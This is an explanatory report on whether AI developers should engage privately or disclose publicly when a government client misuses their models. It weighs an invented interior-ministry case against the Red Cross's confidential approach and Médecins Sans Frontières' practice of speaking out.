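# Quiet engagement or public disclosure when AI developers find misuse by powerful clients

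## The choice a developer faces when a powerful client misuses its AI

Companies that build AI models or run the cloud services that host them (both called "developers" here) sell to governments as well as to businesses and private users. Their contracts usually include a usage policy, which lists what clients may not do with the technology. When a developer finds that a government or another very large client is breaking this policy, or using the product to violate people's basic rights, it has to decide what to do and whom to tell. Confidential engagement means raising the abuse only with the party responsible, in order to change its conduct. Public disclosure means telling the public about the misuse, with or without naming the client. Denunciation means naming the client and condemning what it did.

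This report uses one invented case throughout. A developer sells access to its model to the interior ministry of a country at peace, under a contract lasting several years, and the ministry pays on time. An employee looking into an odd jump in traffic reads some of the ministry's requests. Officials have been giving the model social media posts, petition signatures and lists of people who attended lawful demonstrations, and asking it to rank the people involved by priority for arrest. None of them has done anything violent. The employee can see the requests and the model's rankings, but not whether the police have arrested anyone because of them.

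Under typical terms the ministry is in breach. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the standard terms for its Claude models, forbids clients to use them to make or even suggest decisions to arrest or detain people, to track anyone's online activity or associations without consent, or to score individuals on their social behaviour without notice or consent. Because the ban covers suggestions, the request for a ranking is itself a breach, whatever the police do next. But the same policy allows Anthropic to agree different terms with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the developer first has to read the contract that this ministry signed.

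"Misuse" can mean a breach of the developer's terms, the law, or basic human rights, and a client can breach one without breaching the others. The ranking may be legal in the ministry's country, and the ministry may well have drafted the relevant law.

### The possible responses

Roughly in order of severity, the developer can:

1. Ask the ministry what it is doing. A question accuses nobody, and there may be an answer, such as a single official acting without orders.
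2. Object privately, by telling the ministry that the use breaks the contract and has to stop.
3. Enlist others privately, for instance a friendly government or another supplier that the minister listens to.
4. Restrict the service, by blocking this kind of request, slowing the account or suspending it.
5. Tell an authority, such as a prosecutor, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, in the ministry's country or in its own.
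6. Disclose without naming, by publishing the fact that a government client used the model to pick critics for arrest.
7. Denounce the ministry by name.
8. Leave, by ending the contract.

The order at the top of this list is debatable. A developer that quietly lets a contract lapse is arguably acting more mildly than one that denounces the minister and goes on selling. Published policies cover only some of the steps. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, if it merely suspects a violation. It promises to report findings to the authorities only in cases involving child sexual abuse or exploitation.

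Several steps can go together, as they did for Paragon, a spyware maker that sells its phone-hacking tool Graphite to governments. Early in 2025 WhatsApp revealed that Graphite had hit 90 people, including journalists, although Paragon's terms forbid its use against journalists, according to coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A person familiar with the matter told the Guardian that Paragon suspended its Italian contract at the first allegation, "out of an abundance of caution", and the company ended it within a week of WhatsApp's announcement, according to the same coverage. Paragon's explanation, in Il Sole 24 Ore, is that it offered Italy's government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used the tool on one of the journalists, and ended the contract when they declined. The Italian parliamentary committee that investigated said instead that the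 intelligence agencies themselves suspended Graphite before the decision to end the contract. The prime minister's office denied that the government or its domestic intelligence services were behind the hacking. Prosecutors later confirmed that activists and a journalist had been targeted.

Paragon says it suspended service, offered an inspection, and then left and publicly explained why. If it had left on the first day, it would have had nothing to offer in exchange for the inspection.

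The order therefore matters, because taking one step can rule out another. In the ministry case, a polite question also warns the officials, who may move the work to an account that the developer does not watch. Suspending the account stops the rankings, at least on this model, but it also removes the employee's means of seeing them. Unlike a suspension, a public statement cannot be reversed. A developer that has already ended the relationship has lost most of its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of a party it does business with.

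### What sets a powerful client apart

Developers already expose small abusers publicly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, some of them apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Another asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government.

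OpenAI published another case in February 2026. The user was associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports online activity against dissidents and critics around the world that was consistent with some of the tactics the user described.

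This is similar in substance to the case of the ministry and its list. But OpenAI could ban the accounts and publish its findings without much difficulty because, by its own account of the 2025 cases, the activity appeared to come from individuals using ChatGPT rather than an institution that had adopted its models. No contract was at stake, and the users had little leverage over the company.

A ministry with a signed contract can retaliate against the developer. After Anthropic tried to keep limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court upheld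 a parallel designation made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Such a client can also invoke secrecy. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the documents were released only because the news site The Intercept sued for them, and many of the roughly 400 pages were heavily redacted. A developer's staff would probably struggle to explain in public that a client had broken a contract if the public isn't allowed to read its wording.

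Those four parallel contracts also show how easily a large buyer can turn to a rival. A ministry with three other suppliers has little reason to worry about losing one.

Some clients go further and negotiate terms in advance that bar the developer from cutting off their access. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 cloud deal with Israel, Google and Amazon reportedly may not suspend or withdraw the government's access even if it violates their terms of service. According to a Guardian investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Israeli officials feared that the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. Google denied wrongdoing, and Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* quotes its spokesperson as saying that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract". If the reported terms are accurate, the two companies gave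 up steps four and eight on the list above before any misuse was known.

The client may also be the authority that would handle a report of the misuse. Someone who finds evidence of a crime would normally go to the police, but in many countries the police answer to the interior ministry, which could itself be the client.

### Proved misuse, suspected misuse and refused terms

Arguments about these cases often conflate three situations. In one, the developer has proof that a client broke the terms. The invented case is of this kind, assuming that the ministry signed standard terms, because the developer's own records contain the requests. But the developer has no proof of harm, since it does not know of any arrests. This lack of proof matters a good deal for what it can truthfully tell the public, and much less for whether it may suspend the account.

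Suspicion is a weaker position, and probably a more common one. A newspaper, a campaign group or an uneasy employee alleges that a client is doing something terrible, and the developer has to find out whether it is true. The Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and civil society groups work together on privacy and free expression, discussed this problem in 2026. *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), its summary of the discussion, notes that an allegation naming a specific product, customer and harm is far easier to investigate than a general charge that a company's services cause harm. Microsoft faced a specific allegation in 2025, that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of civilians' phone calls on Microsoft's infrastructure. Suspicion can justify questions, and perhaps a temporary suspension like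 the one Paragon says it imposed. It is a poor basis for denunciation, because a false accusation wrongs the client and makes the next true one harder to believe.

In the remaining situation, the client refuses the developer's terms but has not misused its AI. US agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement were frustrated by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to a Semafor report cited by Gizmodo. The Pentagon's dispute with the company was over a demand that developers permit "all lawful use". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's civilian purchasing, had drafted a similar clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments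 show* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency has since turned the draft into a proposed rule, which Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were still contesting in August on various grounds.

The government's side has a respectable case. Governments have legal duties towards their citizens, and it is not obvious that a technology company's founders or investors should decide what a state may do. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, grant that the "all lawful use" standard looks reasonable at first but give three reasons against it. First, national law can fall short of international human rights standards. Their American examples are the lack of a federal privacy law and the warrantless collection of citizens' data under a foreign intelligence statute. Second, governments break their own laws, sometimes after signalling that they will. Third,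 a company that accepts the standard from the US government will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a worse government elsewhere.

If the invented ministry had signed an "all lawful use" contract, and its country's law allowed the arrests, the developer would have no breach to report. It could only object on human rights grounds to a use it had agreed to sell. The terms of a contract therefore determine how much of a client's later conduct counts as a breach. Because the Anthropic dispute was about terms, it is imperfect evidence of what happens to a developer that catches a client misusing its AI.

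### The Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and the law of war

Aid organisations have argued over a similar choice since the Second World War. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, did not at first plan to work in the field. It began because national Red Cross societies, which had a reputation for being close to their own governments, asked for relief workers whom all parties could accept, and it has worked on both sides of conflicts since. It prefers to press governments and armed groups in confidence. According to its *Our modes of action*, the ICRC first tries private persuasion, then turns to influential third parties who will keep the matter confidential, and denounces publicly only when every other reasonable means has failed. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which French doctors and journalists founded in 1971, provides medical care and treats speaking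 out as part of its job. Its *Temoignage, bearing witness and speaking out* defines témoignage, or bearing witness, as raising awareness of what MSF staff see, "either in private or in public". Both organisations appeal to international humanitarian law, which limits the effects of armed conflict by protecting people who are not fighting and restricting the means and methods of warfare. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has accepted.

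The ICRC and MSF differ less than their reputations suggest. The ICRC sometimes denounces abuses, and MSF's original charter, reprinted in MSF (2022), told members to refrain from publicly judging events, forces or leaders "who have accepted their assistance". They still disagree about when to speak out and how much to risk by doing so.

Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, apart from a few peacetime duties, as the ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law?* explains. It therefore does not govern an interior ministry in a country at peace, though human rights law does. Both would apply to a military client in a war.

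Aid organisations in war zones are a useful comparison because they face much the same dilemma as a developer with a government contract. They see abuses that outsiders cannot, but only because the party committing the abuses lets them in, and that party can expel them if they speak out. People have argued about the aid organisations' dilemma for eighty years, much longer than they have about the developer's. The two fields have also begun to work together. The Global Network Initiative ran a working group on technology companies in armed conflict in partnership with the ICRC.

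### Where the two sides part

Much of the argument depends on whether publicity works. Confidentiality would be hard to defend if exposure reliably made governments stop, but denouncing them would be self-indulgent if they reliably behaved worse as a result. Evidence about these effects would not settle the matter for people who share MSF's position, as quoted in *Communiquer, témoigner, résister* (2025), that bearing witness is worth doing for its own sake, even where nobody expects it to change anything.

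Another question is whether privacy preserves the developer's influence. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* presents confidentiality as the reason its staff can gain access and deal with violations while they are happening. Confidentiality can help a developer in the same way only if the ministry wants something from it badly enough to listen. That may be the case if the developer's model is much better than the alternatives. If the ministry can switch suppliers in a week, the developer may have no influence to preserve.

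People also disagree about how much a developer can know about a client's use of its AI. The invented employee was lucky to know as much as they did. The Global Network Initiative warns that companies may be unable to see how governments end up using their services. Nvidia made a related complaint about the proposed US purchasing rule, which Will reports could impose obligations on publishers of open models who never receive or process government data. A developer that sees little of how a client uses its AI has less to disclose and is more likely to be wrong about what happened.

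The humanitarian comparison is weakest on whether supplying the tool changes the developer's duty. An aid worker who learns of an abuse is a witness to it, whereas the developer's model produced the list ranking people for arrest. Allison-Hope and Levine, drawing on the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, argue that a company which can reasonably foresee harm from its products should act to avoid, prevent or mitigate it. That argument doesn't apply to a nurse in a field hospital. A defender of quiet engagement can reply that if the developer withdraws, the ministry will buy from someone who never reads the requests. That may be true, and it is a reason to try talking first. But the ICRC's silence about a prison helps its delegates stay in touch with the prisoners, while a developer that keeps quiet and leaves the service running continues to rank people for arrest,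 and those people gain nothing from its silence unless the talks succeed.

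## The case for confidential engagement: the Red Cross

The ICRC gets access in return for its silence. Before its delegates visit a prison, the authorities must accept five conditions that the ICRC calls non-negotiable. The delegates must be able to see every detainee covered by the Geneva Conventions or the access agreement, and every part of the premises that detainees use. They must be able to interview detainees of their choice in private, and to return as often as necessary. The authorities must also provide a full list of detainees or let the delegates compile one.

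The visit starts with a meeting where the people who run the prison explain how it works and what has changed since last time. Staff then take the delegates round the cells, kitchens, clinics, punishment cells and interrogation rooms. The private interviews come next and usually take up most of the visit. At the end the delegates tell the people in charge what they found, propose changes and note the response.

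The ICRC may then submit a confidential written report. Delegates pass on what a detainee told them only if that person expressly agrees, and they check each account against other sources and their own observations. According to a legal post on the ICRC's blog, a ministry that receives a report may share it with its superiors and with other parts of the executive that have to act on it, but not with parliament or the courts.

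The delegates then return to look for the same people, because a single visit achieves little and a prisoner who has talked to outsiders may suffer for it. A government also finds it harder to make someone disappear once the ICRC has recorded their name.

### Why the ICRC keeps its findings private

The ICRC works confidentially mainly to keep its access to prisoners. Outside wars between states, it has to negotiate that access, sometimes with armed groups. Prisoners generally worry more about being abandoned than about getting their situation into the newspapers.

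Safety is another reason for confidentiality. In a memorandum on its legal protections, the ICRC (2016) points out that its staff can move around conflict zones without armed protection because the parties trust them to keep their findings confidential. Prisoners also take a risk, and will speak openly only if they believe that doing so won't bring harm to them or their relatives.

The ICRC also argues that officials talk more frankly in private. This seems plausible. A prison governor who is told privately that guards are beating prisoners can discipline the guards quietly, but he may feel obliged to deny everything if he reads about it in the newspaper.

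Perhaps the best argument for confidential engagement is that private talks can start while the abuse is still going on. A conviction five years later may deter other torturers, but it comes too late to help the people being tortured now.

The argument from access is weaker for an AI developer than for the Red Cross, because the employee in the invented case didn't need the ministry's permission to read its requests. The arguments from candour and timing apply better. An official may well explain a list of names to a supplier in private but refuse to discuss it with a journalist, and the people on the list need help before the police arrive.

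### When the silence ends

The ICRC keeps its talks with authorities confidential on the condition that they commit to taking account of its recommendations. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations* (2005), which replaced guidelines from 1981, sets out the rules. The ICRC published them partly so that governments could predict what it would do. If private talks don't have the desired effect, it may turn to what it calls subsidiary modes of action, and it tries to return to private talks as soon as it can.

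The mildest of these is humanitarian mobilisation, the ICRC's name for privately approaching influential third parties, usually other governments. Its legal basis is the first article of all four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules. The ICRC may share confidential information for this purpose, but only what is strictly necessary, and it gives no opinion on what the other government should do.

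The next step is a public statement about the quality of the dialogue. The ICRC says that its talks with a party are going badly, or that the party has responded poorly to its recommendations on some problem. It may mention the problem in general terms, but it does not say which law the party has broken, describe the consequences in detail or reveal what it recommended. The ICRC hopes that some embarrassment will make the party talk seriously. The statement also protects the ICRC, since outsiders might otherwise take its silence to mean that all is well or that it tacitly approves. A developer could copy this step fairly easily, because it requires no proof of harm.

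Public condemnation goes further. The ICRC states publicly that acts attributable to a party violate humanitarian law, whether or not the public already knows of them. Four conditions have to hold, all at once:

1. The violations are major, and they are repeated or likely to be repeated. The 1981 guidelines asked for violations that were large-scale and repeated, so the newer wording lets the ICRC speak before a second massacre.
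2. Delegates saw the violations with their own eyes, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and on what scale.
3. Confidential talks have failed to end the violations, and so has mobilisation where the ICRC tried it. The ICRC must have exhausted every other reasonable means of influence, at the levels of authority that matter most. The commentary also allows for authorities whom the ICRC cannot reach at all, where it is convinced that only public pressure can help.
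4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened. The ICRC has to consider their long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, and it accepts a greater responsibility when it witnesses particularly serious events that the public doesn't know about.

The first two conditions concern facts, and the third mostly concerns effort. The fourth is the hardest because the ICRC must predict, on its own, how a violent government will react to criticism.

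The ICRC's *Doctrine sur l'approche confidentielle du Comité international de la Croix-Rouge (CICR)* (2012) mostly formalises existing practice. Delegates are to make clear to the authorities that confidentiality depends on progress, and the ICRC signs no agreement that guarantees confidentiality unconditionally. The ICRC must not let its silence legitimise a situation that has no prospect of real improvement. Only its most senior bodies can decide to break confidentiality, and they tell the authorities before denouncing them. Even then, the ICRC discloses only enough to show that the situation is unacceptable, and it never names the individuals it suspects.

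If a public denunciation would seriously endanger the people the ICRC wants to protect, or its own staff, the same policy allows it to suspend its work or withdraw instead. It can then decide whether to announce that decision publicly.

The policy commits the ICRC to judging its actions largely by their foreseeable consequences, but one footnote allows it, in exceptional cases, to denounce major violations even with no prospect of concrete results. The footnote doesn't say which cases qualify, though a repeat of 1942 is an obvious candidate.

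### Why its staff don't testify

The ICRC's confidential approach would not work if a court could order delegates to repeat what they had heard. A government that lets delegates interview its prisoners is letting outsiders collect evidence against it. Sensible officials would refuse access if a prosecutor could later call those delegates as witnesses.

The question reached the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, when a prosecutor wanted to call a former ICRC employee as a witness. In July 1999, in the Simić case, the judges refused to allow it. According to the memorandum, they accepted that the ICRC needs confidentiality to do the job that the Geneva Conventions give it, and concluded that states, by joining the Conventions, had agreed to keep the ICRC staff's information out of court. They found the same right in customary law, and declined to weigh that right against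 the value of the evidence.

The International Criminal Court wrote this protection into its rules. Its judges cannot use what present or former ICRC staff learned through their work unless the ICRC agrees or has already made the information public. They can ask the ICRC to reconsider if the evidence is of great importance, and they can use the same evidence if someone else obtained it independently. No other organisation has this protection before the Court, and the Yugoslav tribunal said that its own ruling "does not open the floodgates" for others. By April 2015 the ICRC also had legal privileges and immunities in 103 countries.

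An AI developer has no legal protection for confidentiality like the ICRC's. Courts can demand its records, and legislators can question its executives. If it promises a ministry confidentiality, it has to make an exception for court orders, which makes the promise less useful to the ministry than the ICRC's. But the risk of disclosure may also give the ministry a reason to fix the problem before anybody asks for the records.

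The ICRC says it supports the prosecution of war criminals, but it won't help convict them. In its 2012 policy, it concedes that this position can look contradictory and that victims may see its refusal to testify as contributing to impunity.

### October 1942

The ICRC's worst failure happened long before it had any of these rules. By the summer of 1942 its senior officials knew of the genocide of the Jews, according to *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address by Bugnion, then the ICRC's director for international law. In April 1942 the German Red Cross had refused to give any more information about "non-Aryan" detainees and asked the ICRC to stop enquiring about them.

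The Committee, the all-Swiss body that governs the ICRC, drafted a public appeal. It covered the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, the treatment of prisoners of war whom the 1929 Geneva Convention did not protect, and the deportation, hostage-taking and massacre of civilians. It did not denounce the genocide. That autumn 21 of the 23 members supported an appeal, according to Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period*, which relies on the Swiss historian Jean-Claude Favez. The Committee decided against it at a meeting on 14 October.

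Bugnion finds several reasons in the letters and minutes. Even the appeal's keenest supporters thought it would change nothing. Members worried about their work for prisoners of war, which was by then enormous. Farré (2012) notes in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* that the American Red Cross shipped more than 200,000 tonnes of goods for Allied prisoners during the war, and the ICRC was an essential link in the delivery chain. A less respectable reason was fear of embarrassing the Swiss government. Philipp Etter, who sat in that government and on the Committee at the same time, helped sway the decision.

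The ICRC chose private representations but made them feebly. In September it had sent Berlin a note suggesting that foreign detainees in the camps should receive letters and parcels on the same terms as civilian internees. Farré calls the note fruitless, although Germany authorised some relief in January 1943, which led to a very modest programme. The ICRC's leaders sent no letter of protest to Hitler or Himmler, did not go to see them, and made no high-level effort for the victims until the summer of 1944. Bugnion faults the ICRC more for this timidity than for its failure to issue a public condemnation.

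At a ceremony in Jerusalem, the ICRC's director of archives called the organisation's silence during the Holocaust "the heart of the moral failure" (JTA, *Red Cross official apologizes for groups stance in Holocaust*, 1997). The ICRC now describes the episode as the greatest failure in its history.

Whether an appeal would have saved anyone remains in dispute. Favez, to whom the ICRC gave free access to its archives, concluded that it "really should have spoken out". JTA's *Red Cross admits failing to save Jews during war* reports that Moreillon, the ICRC official who had hired Favez, did not believe an appeal would have helped. Moreillon also wrote that in October 1942 the ICRC had mostly indirect and incomplete information. That is hard to reconcile with Bugnion's account, in which a leading Committee member confirmed to an American consul, only three weeks after the meeting, that Hitler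 had ordered the Reich emptied of Jews, and added that this could only mean one thing. Moreillon may be right that an appeal would not have swayed Berlin, but it might have helped in countries allied with Germany. A handful of delegates in Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria did manage to spare some people from deportation, and an appeal might have given them more leverage.

It is unclear whether the modern rules would have produced a different decision. The violations were as major as any in history, and reliable sources probably existed. The third condition is harder to apply because it requires the ICRC to have tried everything else first, and an organisation that complains timidly can go on for years without doing so. The fourth depends on whose interests count. Members in 1942 were afraid of losing their access to prisoners of war, who were not the people being deported. The 2005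 wording refers to those "affected or threatened", which most naturally means the victims of the violation in question. But the ICRC's current guidance also tells it to weigh the risk to the people it is trying to help, which could include the prisoners of war. A developer with other customers in the same country faces a smaller version of this problem, and it will be tempted to count its own revenue among the interests at stake.

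### Myanmar, 2007

On 29 June 2007 the ICRC publicly condemned the government of Myanmar in a press release that closely matches the four conditions (ICRC, 2007). Every year the prison system forced thousands of detainees to carry loads for the army, and some of them were murdered. Along the Thai border soldiers destroyed food supplies, killed villagers and drove people from their homes. The evidence came from the delegates' own observations and from private interviews with thousands of civilians and detainees. The ICRC had raised these abuses repeatedly, and the authorities had refused to discuss them seriously. It also publicly reminded every state party to the Geneva Conventions of its duty to ensure respect for them, though it normally makes such appeals to third parties in private.

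In the release, the ICRC says little about how publicity would help the victims, which is the fourth condition. But by then it had little access left to protect. Since late 2005 the government had stopped it from visiting prisons on its usual terms, and in 2006 asked it to close its offices in conflict areas. The ICRC had gathered most of its evidence between 2000 and 2005. For at least a year and a half, it could not visit prisoners properly and still did not tell the public what it knew. According to its own annual account, it tried and failed to restart the dialogue in 2007 before speaking publicly.

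Whether the delay was reasonable depends on how likely the talks were to revive. If they were unlikely to, the delay harmed villagers without good reason.

The government did not expel the ICRC. An interview on ReliefWeb from later that year describes a much smaller operation, with its main office in Yangon, another in Mandalay and an orthopaedic centre in the south-east, and staff who still helped families to visit detained relatives. Much of the shrinkage came before the condemnation, so it shouldn't be blamed on the condemnation. Because the ICRC had already lost good access by then, Myanmar also doesn't show that an organisation can denounce a government and keep such access.

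Such condemnations are rare. Oneindia (2007) lists five earlier occasions when the ICRC went public about violations: Rhodesia in 1979, the Iran-Iraq war in 1987, Bosnia in 1992, Rwanda in 1994, and the route of Israel's West Bank barrier in 2004. Myanmar makes six in 28 years. A defender would say that this rarity gives each statement its force, but it also means that a government can abuse people for a long time before it has much reason to fear public condemnation.

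### Iraq, 2003 and 2004

In February 2004 the ICRC gave the American-led coalition in Iraq a confidential report on what its delegates had found in coalition prisons during 2003. Someone outside the ICRC leaked the report, and the Wall Street Journal published excerpts on 7 May. The excerpts made the ICRC look well informed, but it objected to the leak because it feared that other governments would think it had changed its methods.

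The leak gives outsiders a rare look at what private pressure had achieved without the public's knowledge. According to its own report, the ICRC sent the coalition a memorandum in May 2003 based on more than 200 allegations of ill-treatment. Among the improvements that followed, foreign detainees no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist". In July the ICRC sent a paper on about 50 allegations from the military intelligence section at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. The coalition closed that section soon afterwards, and the delegates observed that ill-treatment of those detainees dropped sharply or even stopped.

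In mid-October 2003, however, delegates at Abu Ghraib found prisoners held naked in bare, dark cells. The delegates broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and the officer in charge of interrogation told them this was "part of the process". In the following weeks, guards took some of the photographs that later made the prison notorious.

Private pressure depends on somebody in the hierarchy who has the power to stop the abuse and doesn't approve of it. At Camp Cropper the complaint apparently reached people who were willing to act on it, while at Abu Ghraib the delegates put their question to a man who regarded the abuse as his method. In the invented case of the interior ministry, if a junior official is compiling the arrest lists on his own initiative, telling the minister may stop it. If the minister ordered the lists, there may be nobody left to persuade.

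The case doesn't show whether publicity would have stopped the abuse at Abu Ghraib in October. Television had already shown the photographs by the time the report leaked, so nobody can separate the effect of the report from the effect of the pictures. And because the ICRC did not leak the report, the episode is weak evidence of how much a deliberate disclosure would have harmed the organization.

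### Objections and replies

Critics of the ICRC have long said that silence can turn into complicity. Bernard Kouchner, a co-founder of MSF, repeatedly cited the ICRC's wartime record when explaining his own work, and MSF's willingness to speak in public grew partly out of that dispute. The ICRC answers that it is silent only towards the public and keeps talking to the people responsible. It also regards public campaigning by others as complementary to its own work. Both replies have some merit, but private talks can be feeble, as they were in 1942. Campaigners also need facts, and if the ICRC is the only outsider with access to a prison, there may be no one else able to campaign about it.

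A second complaint is that outsiders cannot check whether the method works. The ICRC's evidence that confidentiality persuades governments is largely its own word. According to the 2005 rules, "years of experience have shown" it, but that experience is confidential. The ICRC opens general files after 40 years and files with personal information after 60. Favez's book shows that it will let a critical historian work in its archives. This is serious accountability, but it is very slow. If the report on Iraq had not leaked, the public would not have learned about Camp Cropper or the warning at Abu Ghraib until the 2040s. A developer that says it is "working with the client" asks for the same trust with a much shorter record, while it profits from the contract.

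A visit can also make a government look respectable. In June 1944 an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, toured the Theresienstadt ghetto. Critics charge that Nazi propagandists used the visit and his report to present a false picture of the camps. The ICRC replies that its presence is never an endorsement, and that a report may leave out a problem because delegates did not see it or because a prisoner did not consent to their raising it. If a government quotes its reports selectively, the ICRC reserves the right to publish everything it has. The five conditions for visits also make it harder to stage a prison, because delegates choose which prisoners to see, talk to them alone and make repeat visits. But a government can still publish a photograph of the delegates at the gate, and most people who see it will never read the ICRC's disclaimer.

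## The case for speaking out: Médecins Sans Frontières

MSF usually traces its origins to a quarrel with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Biafra fought to secede from Nigeria between 1967 and 1970, and French doctors worked there under the ICRC after promising not to speak about what they saw. One of them, Bernard Kouchner, later wrote that he broke the promise because he "did not want to repeat the mistake of the ICRC" during the Second World War. After returning to France, he formed a committee against genocide in Biafra, and he called this the origin of MSF.

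Brauman (2012), in *Médecins Sans Frontières and the ICRC*, explains how the historian Marie-Luce Desgrandchamps corrected MSF's founding story. Kouchner and a colleague, Max Récamier, published articles about the horrors of Biafra but did not accuse the Nigerian government in them. The ICRC asked Le Monde for permission to reprint long excerpts from one of the articles in its own journal, and both men later went back to Biafra with the Red Cross. The story of a break took hold only at the end of the 1970s, when the press became interested in humanitarian work. Brauman, who was MSF's president from 1982 to 1994, also describes the accusation of genocide as mainly a political tool for winning support for Biafra's independence, so on his account the witnesses in MSF's founding story had repeated one side's war propaganda.

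MSF's original charter banned public judgements, which suited most of its founders. One of them, Gérard Pigeon, told a newspaper in 1971 that "doctors don't go to be witnesses" and that countries would admit doctors who kept quiet, an argument the ICRC could also have made.

According to Weissman's history of MSF's public statements, *Silence Heals…from the Cold War to the War on Terror*, nobody publicly broke the rule until 1977. That year Claude Malhuret, back from the camps for Cambodian refugees in Thailand, said on French television that the Khmer Rouge were exterminating whole sections of the population. The following year MSF's president told staff to report abuses to its governing bureau, which would decide whether to inform the public when MSF was the only witness. Kouchner wanted speaking out to be MSF's main purpose, while Malhuret wanted it to grow out of professional medical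 work. Kouchner lost the argument and left in 1979. The Belgian, Dutch, Spanish and Swiss sections, founded in the 1980s, opposed the French practice of speaking out until the Cold War ended, and the movement did not remove the silence clauses from its charter until 1991 or 1992.

### What témoignage is for

In the principles it adopted at Chantilly, France, in 1997, MSF calls témoignage an "integral complement" to medical work, done with the intention of "improving the situation for populations in danger". *Communicating, witnessing, resisting*, by Bussotti, Varraine-Leca and Deprade, quotes these phrases alongside MSF's later statement that bearing witness has value even when it changes nothing. The two positions can conflict, because someone who speaks to improve the situation should keep quiet if speaking would make it worse, while someone who values witness for its own sake has less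 reason to consider that risk.

The argument most relevant to an AI developer is that help can end up serving the abuser. In January 2012 MSF's Belgian section publicly denounced torture in Misrata, Libya, where the new authorities expected its doctors to treat prisoners so that interrogations could resume. MSF works in many countries that practise torture, but according to Brauman it objected in Misrata because its treatment would have made the torture more effective. An outsider who can't prevent a crime, he argues, can still refuse to take part in it. The ICRC responded with an update stressing that its delegates were present in the detention centres, which Brauman took as indirect criticism. The developer in the invented case is in much the same position as the doctors in Misrata, because its model does some of the ministry's work.

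Silence can also mislead the public, which may assume that conditions are tolerable if an aid organisation works in a country without complaint. Brauman accepts that this matters less where journalists and human rights groups already report the abuses, because an aid worker's silence then misleads nobody. MSF claims the right to speak about repeated abuses that only its members have witnessed. Hardly anyone outside the ministry and the developer could know about the arrest rankings, so by this standard the developer has a strong reason to speak.

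MSF's members also argue that medicine cannot solve a political problem. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, MSF treated wounded people who were murdered after they went home. In Faith & Leadership's *Laurence Binet case studies help Doctors Without Borders understand its history*, Binet, MSF's director of studies, likened the work to treating people "in the middle of a slaughterhouse". In June 1994, MSF's French section published an appeal for armed intervention. This argument depends on someone outside being able and willing to act.

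Brauman also disputes the ICRC's calculation about access. Many MSF members, including him, at first assumed that the ICRC had leaked its own report on coalition prisons in Iraq, and were disappointed to learn that it hadn't. He thinks a discreet leak would have pushed the American authorities to act quickly, and that the ICRC might have gained enough public esteem to make up for any prisons it could no longer visit. He more or less admits that this is a guess, but the ICRC's prediction that it would lose access is also a guess.

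MSF has its own interest in being heard. It gets 99% of its funds from private donors, and Bussotti and colleagues describe public communication as primarily a matter of institutional survival. A developer usually has a financial interest in staying quiet, because it loses revenue if it loses the client. These interests give both organisations reason to distrust their own judgement about when to speak.

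### Ethiopia, 1985

During the famine of 1984 and 1985, Ethiopia's government used food aid to empty rebel areas in the north. It gave food only to families that agreed to resettle in the south. If they refused, it took them at gunpoint. Soldiers rounded people up in the camps where MSF's French section worked. The soldiers often drove them away in trucks requisitioned from aid organisations, according to Binet's *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986* (2026). MSF estimated that at least 100,000 people died during the transfers or in the first three months after them.

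In autumn 1985 the French section publicly denounced the transfers. It also condemned the authorities' refusal to let it open a feeding centre at Kelala that could have saved several thousand children. It asked donors and other aid organisations to join it in demanding a halt to the deportations, but they would not. The government expelled the section within weeks.

Most other agencies said nothing, although some privately agreed with MSF's analysis. Others called its position political, as did Bob Geldof, who had organised the Live Aid concert for Ethiopia. Cultural Survival, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, reported that former Ethiopian relief officials confirmed the diversion of food and transport. The agencies defended their silence by saying that they wanted to help as many people as possible, and that a hostile government might expel them at "the slightest provocation". MSF's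 expulsion suggests they were right to worry.

After MSF campaigned in Europe and the United States in 1986, the Ethiopian authorities temporarily suspended the transfers. MSF may deserve some credit, but the authorities had paused and resumed transfers before the denunciation, so the later pause is weak evidence that speaking out worked.

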